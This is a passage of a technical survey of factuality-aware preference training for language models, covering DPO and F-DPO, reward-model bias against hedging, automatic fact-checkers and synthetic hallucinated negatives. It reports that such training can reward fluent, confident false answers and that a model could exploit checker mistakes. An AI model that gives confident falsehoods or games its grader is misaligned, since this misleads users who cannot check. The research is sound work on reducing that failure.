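# Training language models against hallucinated answers: factuality-aware preference methods and their effects on truthfulness and calibration

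## Why preference training can reward false answers

Factuality-aware preference training is a family of methods for making a language model state fewer falsehoods. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and it answers a question by generating a likely continuation. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it to act as an assistant. Much of that adjustment uses comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person or another program preferred. Ordinary comparisons do not reliably favour the true answer, so a model that learns from them can become more fluent but less accurate. Factuality-aware methods add information about which answer is correct.

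A *hallucination* is a fluent but false or unsupported statement by a model. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a generated biography that describes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist.

*Truthfulness* is the extent to which a model's statements are true, including whether it avoids repeating common misconceptions. A model is being truthful when it states that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, even though many people believe it is.

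A *grounded response* is one whose claims are supported by evidence, such as a supplied document. If a product sheet says a battery lasts ten hours and a generated description repeats that figure, the description is grounded in the sheet, even if the real battery lasts six. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) therefore asked raters separately whether a response was factually wrong regardless of the request and whether it misrepresented information in the request.

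*Calibration* is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of a hundred answers that a model gives with 70% confidence, about seventy should be right. If only forty are, the model is overconfident. A calibrated model can still give many false answers, as long as its confidence in them is low.

### From imitation to comparison

The usual first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable, word by word. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the response, as is standard in pretraining.

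Tian and colleagues show why this penalty does not always favour accuracy. Suppose a model is asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born and almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?". The reply is correct, but the training text may word its answer differently. If the model gives that wording a probability of 0.0001, the penalty is about 9.2. A vaguer model, which spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones, might give the same wording a probability of 0.02, for a penalty of only 3.9. Imitation has another limit. SFT raises the probability of good examples but offers no direct way to make a fluent mistake less likely, as Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*.

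Preference training uses *preference pairs*, each made up of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. Chaduvula and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One response is "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" and the other is "Canberra." An annotator may well choose the first because it is more polished, even though Canberra is correct. This example is useful for tracing how a bad label affects the mathematics of training.

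Most preference training starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning wins and losses in paired contests into ratings. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ an unobserved score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference in scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

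Here $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The reward $r$ is whatever score best predicts the judges' choices, and nothing in the formula refers to truth. If judges tend to pick the Sydney sentence, it has the higher reward.

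In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate *reward model* to estimate $r$. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy of itself, the *reference model*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter method, known as DPO. The classic procedure keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

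### The DPO loss

The shortcut depends on a piece of algebra. For any reward, the language model that best balances high scores against drift has a known form, and rearranging that form expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. It is the same for both members of a pair, however, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training drives down:

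$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
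- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same response.
- $\rho(y)$ is the model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. It exceeds 1 when training has made the response more probable.
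- $\beta$ is a positive number that developers set. It governs how strongly the penalty holds the model near the reference.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma$ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the annotator chose Sydney. The reference model gives the Sydney sentence a probability of 0.02 and the bare "Canberra." a probability of 0.10, with other wordings making up the rest, and $\beta$ is set to 1 to simplify the arithmetic. The model starts training identical to its reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. If later updates double the probability of the Sydney sentence and halve that of "Canberra.", the logarithms become 0.693 and −0.693. Their difference is 1.386, $\sigma$ of that is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.223.

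| Stage | P(Sydney sentence) | P("Canberra.") | Difference inside σ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After some updates | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.386 | 0.223 | 0.20 |
| After more updates | 0.08 | 0.025 | 2.773 | 0.061 | 0.06 |

As the loss steadily decreased, the model went from assigning the true answer five times the probability of the false one to assigning the false answer more than three times the probability of the true one.

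The last column of the table comes from the gradient, the direction and size of the change that a pair makes to the model's weights. Writing $\hat r(x,y)$ for $\beta \log \rho(y)$, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

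The bracketed term sets the direction of the update, so descending the loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The weight sets how strongly the pair affects the update. It starts at exactly one half for every pair, true or false, because the model and its reference assign the same probabilities and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. As the model separates the two responses, the weight shrinks towards zero. A smaller $\beta$ slows this decline. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same changes in probability would leave weights of 0.47 and 0.43.

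The weight can also rise above a half. If other training examples had doubled the probability of "Canberra." and halved that of the Sydney sentence, the weight for this pair would be 0.8, with $\beta$ back at 1. The weight on a wrongly labelled pair therefore increases as the model moves towards the correct answer.

### How confident errors win comparisons

Checking a response's facts takes an annotator more work than noticing that it is well written. Tian and colleagues cite a report that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one generated biography of a well-known person. Annotators who are paid little to rate many responses therefore have a reason to judge them by tone.

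Hosking and colleagues directly measured how tone affects raters' judgments. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and used an instruction that the raters never saw to make some outputs assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, with directions to look facts up, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of cases for the assertive outputs and 7.1% for the cautious ones, while the researchers reported them in 24.6% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers thus reported fewer errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found them about twice as often. The researchers are not a neutral panel, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, but neither fact explains why the crowdworkers ranked the two styles in the opposite order. Assertiveness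 also correlated with higher overall quality scores (0.68), although a correlation cannot show which causes the other.

Reward models, which often stand in for human judges, can score a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, comparing scores with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" at the start of an answer. A sensible reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. One of the five was then first on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard ranking of reward models. It scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time on multiple-choice school mathematics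 and 46.3% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Another of the five, AllenAI-Llama-8B, departed from this pattern on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with tempting false options, where it usually scored a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one. Fein and colleagues could remove most of the penalty on hedging by deleting a single direction from a reward model's internal activations, without lowering its average accuracy on RewardBench 2. This suggests that the penalty is largely separable from how the models judge quality.

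*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found mainly a bias against hedging rather than a preference for emphasis. When an older open reward model scored replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. In the preference datasets behind that model, judges had chosen hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and had also slightly preferred plain texts to emphatic ones. The pattern may differ when confidence is stated as a number, since *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models favoured high confidence scores regardless of response quality.

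These results only partly fit the Australian example, since neither response hedges. If the Sydney sentence wins, it does so because it is fuller and better phrased. Evidence on that kind of polish comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbot answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to about 127,000 of these votes, adjusting for which chatbots were competing and for other features of style. A one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same difference in length with 8.3% higher odds. These associations may not be causal, since a longer answer may simply be more complete. Nevertheless, the platform's dataset paper, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that longer and more confident answers may win over cautious ones of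 similar quality.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 304 participants that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most, while highly confident answers reversed fewer opinions. More confidence is therefore not always more persuasive, but this does not contradict the findings on ratings, because the experiment measured beliefs rather than preferences. Confident errors do mislead people who cannot check them. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants relied on confidently worded wrong answers about capital cities 73% of the time. Each wrong answer was the country's largest non-capital city, as Sydney is in Australia.

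DPO has little protection against such labels. Xiao and colleagues note that a separate reward model can smooth over noisy labels, whereas DPO tends to fit the pairs it receives. When Chaduvula and colleagues applied standard DPO to seven open models, the hallucination rate fell in two and rose in five, including Qwen2-7B, where it went from 18.2% to 23.8%. They counted a response as hallucinated if a judging model gave it less than 5 out of 10 for factuality. They attribute the increases to training that rewards fluent, confident answers, though the comparison does not isolate that cause. To address the problem, they propose F-DPO, which builds factuality labels into the loss.

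Wrong answers also differ in how regularly they recur. *Bias* is the part of a model's error that comes from consistently favouring a wrong answer, such as naming Sydney every time it is asked for Australia's capital. *Variance* is the part that comes from giving different answers across repeated samples or rewordings of the question, such as Canberra, then Melbourne, then Sydney.

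## Where the factuality labels come from

The Sydney pair trains a model badly because nothing in it shows which city is the capital. A *factuality label* adds this information by marking whether a checker judged a response, a sentence or a single claim factual or hallucinated. Human fact-checkers are too slow to label thousands of pairs, so developers automate the work by checking claims against outside references, measuring how consistently a model gives the same answer, or using another model as a judge. All of these methods produce some wrong labels, and DPO fits the model to those as well as the correct ones.

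### Checking claims against references

A paragraph of generated text usually mixes true and false statements, and one mark for the whole paragraph hides the mixture. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore divided each text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. They then scored the text by the share of those facts that a chosen reference supports:

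$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in response $y$, $C$ is the reference, and the bracketed term equals 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A biography with 30 facts, 21 of them supported, scores 0.7. A model's overall FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not lower it.

A "supported" label means that the reference source backs a claim, which is not quite the same as the claim being true. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the reference. When they searched the wider web for 30 claims about lesser-known people that Wikipedia did not support, they found support for three.

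Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. One language model splits the text into facts, a retrieval system picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a second model uses them to label each fact "True" or "False". Some versions add a statistical test of how well the reference text predicts the words of the fact.

The best automatic version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. One version scored ChatGPT's biographies at 58.7%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators. The same version was much less accurate on individual facts, with an F1 of 70.5 out of 100 for finding unsupported ones. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that lacked support with the share of unsupported facts that were flagged. The average was close to the human score because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled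 out. A preference label compares only two responses with a few dozen facts each, so mistakes have less chance to cancel out.

With ChatGPT as the checker, retrieving passages raised F1 from 25.4 to 80.2 on biographies ChatGPT had written. One version that used passages still accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian. Min and colleagues attribute this error to a strong association between names and nationalities.

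Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable statements, but many other answers also contain advice, opinions and examples. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticised earlier tools for extracting claims from all of this material. One such tool, SAFE, turned a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Since every claim counts equally, trivial true claims can reduce an error's effect on the score.

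VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a specific event or state. A model reads each sentence along with its neighbours, so that it can replace "he" or "it" with a name. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a model compares it with up to ten search results. The score also takes length into account:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

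$S$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ the total number of claims, and $K$ the median number of claims in responses to that kind of prompt. If $K$ is 20, a response with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.8. A response whose only claim is supported has perfect precision ($P = 1$) but scores about 0.1.

Song and colleagues label a claim "unsupported" if search results either contradict it or don't settle it. When annotators compared 320 claims with their search results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8%, and did not settle the rest. For example, no search result confirmed or denied that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, so that claim counted as unsupported. A model that learns from such labels may therefore learn to avoid claims that are hard to look up, including true ones.

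*Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and researchers at Meta have made VeriScore fast enough to score responses during training.

### FactTune: references against self-consistency

Tian and colleagues' method, FactTune, was an early demonstration that automatic labels could drive preference training. They tested two kinds of label on the same tasks, which makes their 2023 results a useful starting point even though the models are now old. The procedure has five steps:

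1. Sample several responses to each prompt from a language model.
2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each response into atomic claims.
3. Score each claim, either against Wikipedia or by the model's confidence.
4. Average the claim scores to get one score per response.
5. Compare every pair of responses to the same prompt, mark the higher-scoring one as chosen, and drop ties.

The prompts asked for biographies of 355 well-known people and for answers to six questions about each of 200 medical conditions. Tian and colleagues held back 59 people and 50 conditions for testing. Each biography prompt had ten responses, which form 45 pairs, and each medical question had six, which form 15. The remaining prompts give 13,320 training pairs for biographies and 13,500 for medicine before ties are removed. Tian and colleagues first trained the model on the sampled responses with supervised fine-tuning, then on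 the pairs with DPO.

For the reference-based score, a small Llama model trained for fact-checking decides whether Wikipedia supports each claim, as in FActScore. The confidence score needs no reference. GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question, and a language model answers it 20 times. A program then groups equivalent answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 12 of 20 answers give 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth, the score is 0.6.

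An ambiguous question can make the model look unsure of a fact. Asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", it might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half. Asking "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids the problem.

As Tian and colleagues describe it, the score depends on the size of the largest group, whether or not the original claim belongs to it. A biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist could earn the same credit on that point as one that calls him a cellist. The label therefore seems to measure how consistent the model is on a topic more than whether each statement is correct. A mistake the model repeats every time would also score highly.

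The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per response. "Before" refers to the model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Model and labels | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, before | 13.78 | 12.16 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Llama-1, reference labels | 14.81 | 3.75 | 10.88 | 4.50 |
| Llama-1, confidence labels | 10.59 | 2.94 | 12.31 | 6.88 |
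| Llama-2, before | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Llama-2, reference labels | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Llama-2, confidence labels | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Reference labels reduced errors and increased the number of correct facts in all four comparisons. In Llama-2's biographies, confidence labels removed almost as many errors, but the model also gave slightly fewer correct facts. Confidence labels helped less with medical answers. With Llama-1, the number of medical errors rose from 6.31 to 6.88, but the number of correct facts rose proportionally more, so the share of correct facts increased from 63.0% to 64.2%. Llama-1 generated the confidence samples in every experiment, including those that trained Llama-2.

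FActScore both labelled the reference-based pairs and graded the results, so a model could have improved its score by exploiting FActScore's mistakes. To test for this, Tian and colleagues hired people to count the errors in responses from Llama-1 before and after training with reference labels. For biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, and FActScore rose similarly, from 66.9% to 92.1%. For medical answers, human-rated accuracy rose by 18 points (66.2% to 83.8%), while FActScore rose by 27 (53.4% to 80.6%). The improvement was therefore real in both domains, but smaller for medical answers than FActScore indicated. The raters used the Wikipedia article that Tian and colleagues assigned, so the comparison tested the automatic checker but not Wikipedia's coverage.

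A labelling error does less harm if it affects both responses in a preference pair equally. Tian and colleagues compared two ways of grouping the sampled answers, a simple word match and a judgment by GPT-3.5. For biographies, 84.0% of facts were correct with the word match and 79.4% with GPT-3.5. They suspect that the word match distorted the scores in a consistent direction, while GPT-3.5 erred in both directions and so reversed the ranking in more pairs.

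FactTune keeps a pair even if its scores barely differ, so one misjudged claim can decide which response is preferred. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) is more selective in building DPO pairs from VeriScore labels. From ten responses to each prompt, it takes the pair with the largest gap in precision and requires that gap to exceed 0.1. The two responses must also differ in length by no more than 10%. Removing false statements tends to shorten a text, so without the length rule DPO can learn to favour short answers instead of accurate ones.

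### A verdict from a judge model

Asking another language model whether a whole response is factual is quicker than splitting the response into claims and searching for each one. Chaduvula and colleagues labelled the training data for F-DPO this way. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each question and response without any reference text, and it returned 0 for factual or 1 for hallucinated.

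Under their labelling prompt, the judge must be "extremely strict" and mark a response as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete, unsupported or unverifiable. The prompt's list of faults starts with factual errors and fabricated details but also includes unverifiable statements, vague reasoning and missing critical facts.

For the evaluation after training, Chaduvula and colleagues gave the same judge model a much more lenient prompt. It includes the line "You are NOT a harsh critic" and bases the factuality score on whether the answer contains clearly false claims. Almost any flaw makes an answer "hallucinated" in the training labels, but in the results an answer counts as hallucinated only if its errors are serious enough to bring the score below 5. Comparisons between trained models are still fair, because the same prompt was used for all of them, but the reported hallucination rate does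 not measure how often a model would fail the strict test used for the training labels.

GPT-4o-mini's assessments of a sample of outputs had a correlation of 0.8 with human annotations, which is strong agreement but does not give an error rate for the strict labels. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that automated judging may introduce systematic biases into the data and the evaluation. They also note that a binary label cannot distinguish a partly correct answer from a wholly false one.

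The strict rule might penalise honest hedging. Suppose a model answers the Australian question with "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure." The city is right, but a judge could call the reply vague and mark it as hallucinated. If the reply were paired with a confident correct answer, it would become the rejected response, and training would make the hedge less likely. If it were paired with the Sydney sentence, both would be labelled hallucinated. F-DPO keeps the annotators' original ranking when labels are equal, so the false answer would remain the chosen response if they had preferred it. This is an inference from the wording of the prompt, not a measured effect.

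Evidence from another task makes the inference more plausible. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people and a judge model graded the same legal answers from GPT-4o, and their grades matched in 88.3% of cases. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and the reverse happened in 0.9%. This means the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, including some that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. It used a different prompt from F-DPO's judge, so the rate does not directly apply to F-DPO.

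A strict prompt also cannot supply knowledge that the judge lacks. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, point out that a judge without references can fail on recent events or rare names, and can give a confident wrong verdict even on familiar subjects, with no warning in either case.

One proposed method accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. If the new verdict is also too uncertain, the judge abstains. Developers set both thresholds using examples with known answers, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit with high probability.

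The observed error rate on those examples could be low by chance, so the method uses a cautious upper estimate, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If 45 of 300 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 15%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 19%. The thresholds would meet a 20% limit but not a 15% one.

When Badshah and colleagues set a 20% limit for Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, it settled about 45% of cases without searching. Their proof applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the procedure tries many combinations and keeps the best, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for this selection. The guarantee also assumes that the known examples resemble the cases to be judged, which may not hold in preference training, where a model's responses change as it learns. They designed the method for evaluation, but developers could use the same rule to leave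 doubtful pairs out of a training set.

### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Errors can enter when answers are split into statements, before any fact-checking begins. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) compared how a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and human annotators did this. The number of statements differed by 18.1% on average, mostly because the model left several facts joined together, and the model omitted 5.9% of the facts. Three experts then judged whether 1,687 statements were consistent with another text. Their agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some apparent checker error is disagreement among people.

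A judge can be fairly accurate once a response is split into atomic facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested a judge on 500 such facts and measured 92% accuracy for short answers and 94% for long ones. The judge's instructions allowed answers that were vague but correct, unlike the strict F-DPO prompt. The researchers had refined those instructions on a separate set of 50 samples, so the accuracy figures apply to a judge carefully tuned for this kind of material.

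Labels are wrong more often on harder examples. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, where each label records whether a document supports a statement. It found that 6.7% of the original labels were wrong and another 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous. An example might be ambiguous because the document has "1000.3" where the statement has "1000".

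They then tested several models before and after correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements:

| Checker | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B, a specialised fact-checker | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 |

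MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among the nine models compared. Small checkers like it matter for training because they can label many responses with little compute, but MiniCheck trailed larger models on claims that required combining several pieces of evidence. Newer models may do better than all nine.

The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. Seo and colleagues used four language models to find suspicious labels, and annotators inspected an example only if at least one model disagreed with the original label, so wrong labels that all four models accepted stayed in the data. Even so, the results show that flawed labels can make a checker look worse than it is and can put checkers in the wrong order.

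### Combining imperfect metrics

Developers can also use several weak checkers and keep only the pairs they agree on. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) did this for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Its two checkers were SBERTScore, which compares the meaning of sentences in the summary and the source, and SummaC, which estimates whether the source logically supports the summary.

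The two metrics use different scales, so Ye and colleagues converted each metric's scores into a preference for one summary in each pair. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed and trained on the rest with DPO. They also generated summaries with similar wording, so that the summaries in a pair would differ more in facts than in style.

Labels are more accurate when two metrics agree on them. Suppose each metric picks the better summary 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 56.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 6.25%. Keeping only the pairs where they agree leaves 62.5% of them, and 90% of those have the correct label. Real metrics share some weaknesses, so the gain is smaller in practice, and the filter keeps any pair that both metrics get wrong.

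Ye and colleagues measured the outcome with AlignScore, another automatic metric of how well a source supports a summary. On news articles, BART, an older summarisation model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6 and a small LLaMA model from 86.1 to 88.7. A breakdown of the LLaMA result shows what each part added:

| Labels used to train LLaMA on news summaries | AlignScore |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.1 |
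| SBERTScore alone | 85.0 |
| SummaC alone | 86.5 |
| Both, including pairs where they disagree | 87.5 |
| Both, only pairs where they agree | 88.7 |

Filtering did not help everywhere. On Reddit posts, it lowered GPT-J's score from 95.6 to 93.7 when the pairs came from the two most probable summaries, possibly because it removed useful examples along with noisy ones. AlignScore also works on a similar principle to SummaC, so part of the improvement may come from that similarity. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because a separate metric, FactCC, also showed gains for every model.

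When Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare the overall quality of the new summaries with that of the original models' summaries, the new ones won fewer than half of the comparisons in seven of eight settings. The trained models had left out details, which lowered the risk of error but made the summaries less informative.

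## How hallucinated negatives are made

A binary factuality label can determine which response DPO should prefer only when a pair contains one true answer and one false one. The proportion of such pairs varies in ordinary preference data, so developers often produce false answers on purpose. A *synthetic hallucinated negative* is a false response that a model is instructed to write, usually by corrupting a correct answer, for use as the rejected response in a pair. These responses are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may contain mistakes that the model being trained would never make.

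### The F-DPO recipe

Chaduvula and colleagues built their training data from the Skywork Reward-Preference corpus, a collection of about 80,000 pairs that people and models had ranked. To add false answers, they gave a language model a question and a correct answer and told it to write a "subtly incorrect version with 2-3 factual errors". The result had to stay fluent, confident and plausible. An invented example shows what this might produce:

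- Correct answer: "Canberra is Australia's capital. Building began in 1913 on a site between Sydney and Melbourne, and Parliament moved there in 1927."
- Corrupted answer: "Canberra is Australia's capital. Building began in 1923 on a site between Sydney and Brisbane, and Parliament moved there in 1927."

Suppose the corpus already holds this question, with the Sydney sentence as the chosen response and the correct answer above as the rejected one. The pair would go through these steps:

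1. A program extracts the prompt and both responses and removes duplicates.
2. GPT-4o-mini, working under the strict labelling prompt, marks the Canberra answer 0 (factual) and the Sydney sentence 1 (hallucinated).
3. The corrupting model rewrites the Canberra answer into the version with 1923 and Brisbane.
4. The program merges the synthetic material with the original pairs and records where each item came from.
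5. It samples from each combination of labels to balance the dataset.
6. Wherever the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. The Canberra answer therefore replaces the Sydney sentence as the chosen response.

Answers are labelled before they are corrupted, so the corrupted versions seem to get their label from how they were made, without a second check. That label would be wrong whenever the corrupting model failed to introduce an error, for instance if it only changed "in 1927" to "in the late 1920s".

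The finished dataset has 45,000 pairs:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 15,000 | 33.3% |
| Factual | Hallucinated | 20,000 | 44.4% |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 10,000 | 22.2% |

Only the 20,000 pairs in the middle row contrast a factual answer with a hallucinated one. They include both swapped pairs, like the Sydney example, and synthetic pairs, but the published counts do not separate the two. The other 25,000 pairs keep their original ranking.

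The F-DPO training data includes pairs in which both answers are hallucinated. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that these pairs still teach other aspects of quality, which indirectly helps accuracy. When they left these pairs out, the hallucination rate rose in three of five models and fell in two. They did not test leaving out the corrupted answers, so their results do not show how much of F-DPO's improvement comes from these synthetic negatives.

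### Why small edits help

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The DPO gradient subtracts the rejected response's terms from the chosen response's terms. Until the two responses differ, their terms are identical and cancel. In the Canberra pair, everything through "Building began in" cancels, so the year is the first part that training acts on. Later terms do not cancel exactly, even where the words match, because the text before them differs.

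When a corrupted answer differs from the original only in a factual error, training targets that fact. If the corrupting model also rephrases the rest of the answer, training targets the phrasing too. F-DPO's prompt allows this because it asks for a rewrite without requiring the model to preserve the remaining wording or the length.

*SFAD* (2026) describes a more controlled procedure for answers based on a supplied document. It splits a response into atomic facts, alters some of them, and has a model turn the altered list back into fluent text. The errors are confined to the altered facts, but the last step can also change the wording elsewhere in the response.

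Meta had already used deliberate edits in 2024 to train the version of Llama 3 that handles images. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a text-only model introduced "subtle but meaningful errors" into existing conversations, such as a different object, a changed attribute or a mistake in a calculation. The original conversation became the chosen response and the edited one the rejected response. Meta also used wrong answers sampled from its own models, but it did not report separate results for the two sources, so it is unclear whether edited errors worked better than sampled ones.

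Small edits also have a drawback. Both versions of the Canberra answer name the right city, so that part of the pair cancels. A model that names Sydney as the capital would learn something about a date and a location, but the pair would not directly train it to correct that mistake.

### Pairing drafts with corrections

Sampling from the model being trained is the most direct way to find its actual mistakes. FactTune did this, but its chosen responses could still contain many errors. In *EVER*, Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) proposed correcting a draft and pairing the corrected version with the original. This reverses the F-DPO method, in which a model starts with a true answer and makes it false.

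EVER checks text one sentence at a time. After writing a sentence, the model picks out details that could be wrong, such as the claim in one of the paper's examples that a family of travelling circus performers raised the gymnast Shin Jea-hwan. It turns each detail into a yes-or-no question and answers "true", "false" or "not enough information", using either its own knowledge or search results. It corrects details that the evidence contradicts, and rewrites the whole sentence if there is not enough evidence to decide. It does this before writing the next sentence, so that an early mistake is less likely to lead to others.

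The experiment on preference training used a looser pairing than the proposal. Kang and colleagues took EVER's corrected biographies as the chosen responses, but for the rejected ones they used 20 other samples about each person instead of the uncorrected drafts. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 pairs and measured its FActScore on biographies of 183 people:

| Source of the chosen biographies | FActScore |
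|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.8% |
| FactTune: the higher-scoring of two samples | 45.4% |
| EVER, with the model checking itself | 47.3% |
| Written from retrieved passages, without correction | 50.2% |
| EVER, checked against search results | 52.8% |
| EVER, written from retrieved passages and checked | 53.9% |

Scores rose as the chosen biographies became better supported. However, the comparison mainly varies the chosen responses, so it provides little evidence about negatives. It does not show whether pairing a draft with its own correction is more effective for training than pairing it with an unrelated sample. There is reason to expect that it would be, because a draft and its correction match more closely in content and wording.

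### A generator trained to be convincingly wrong

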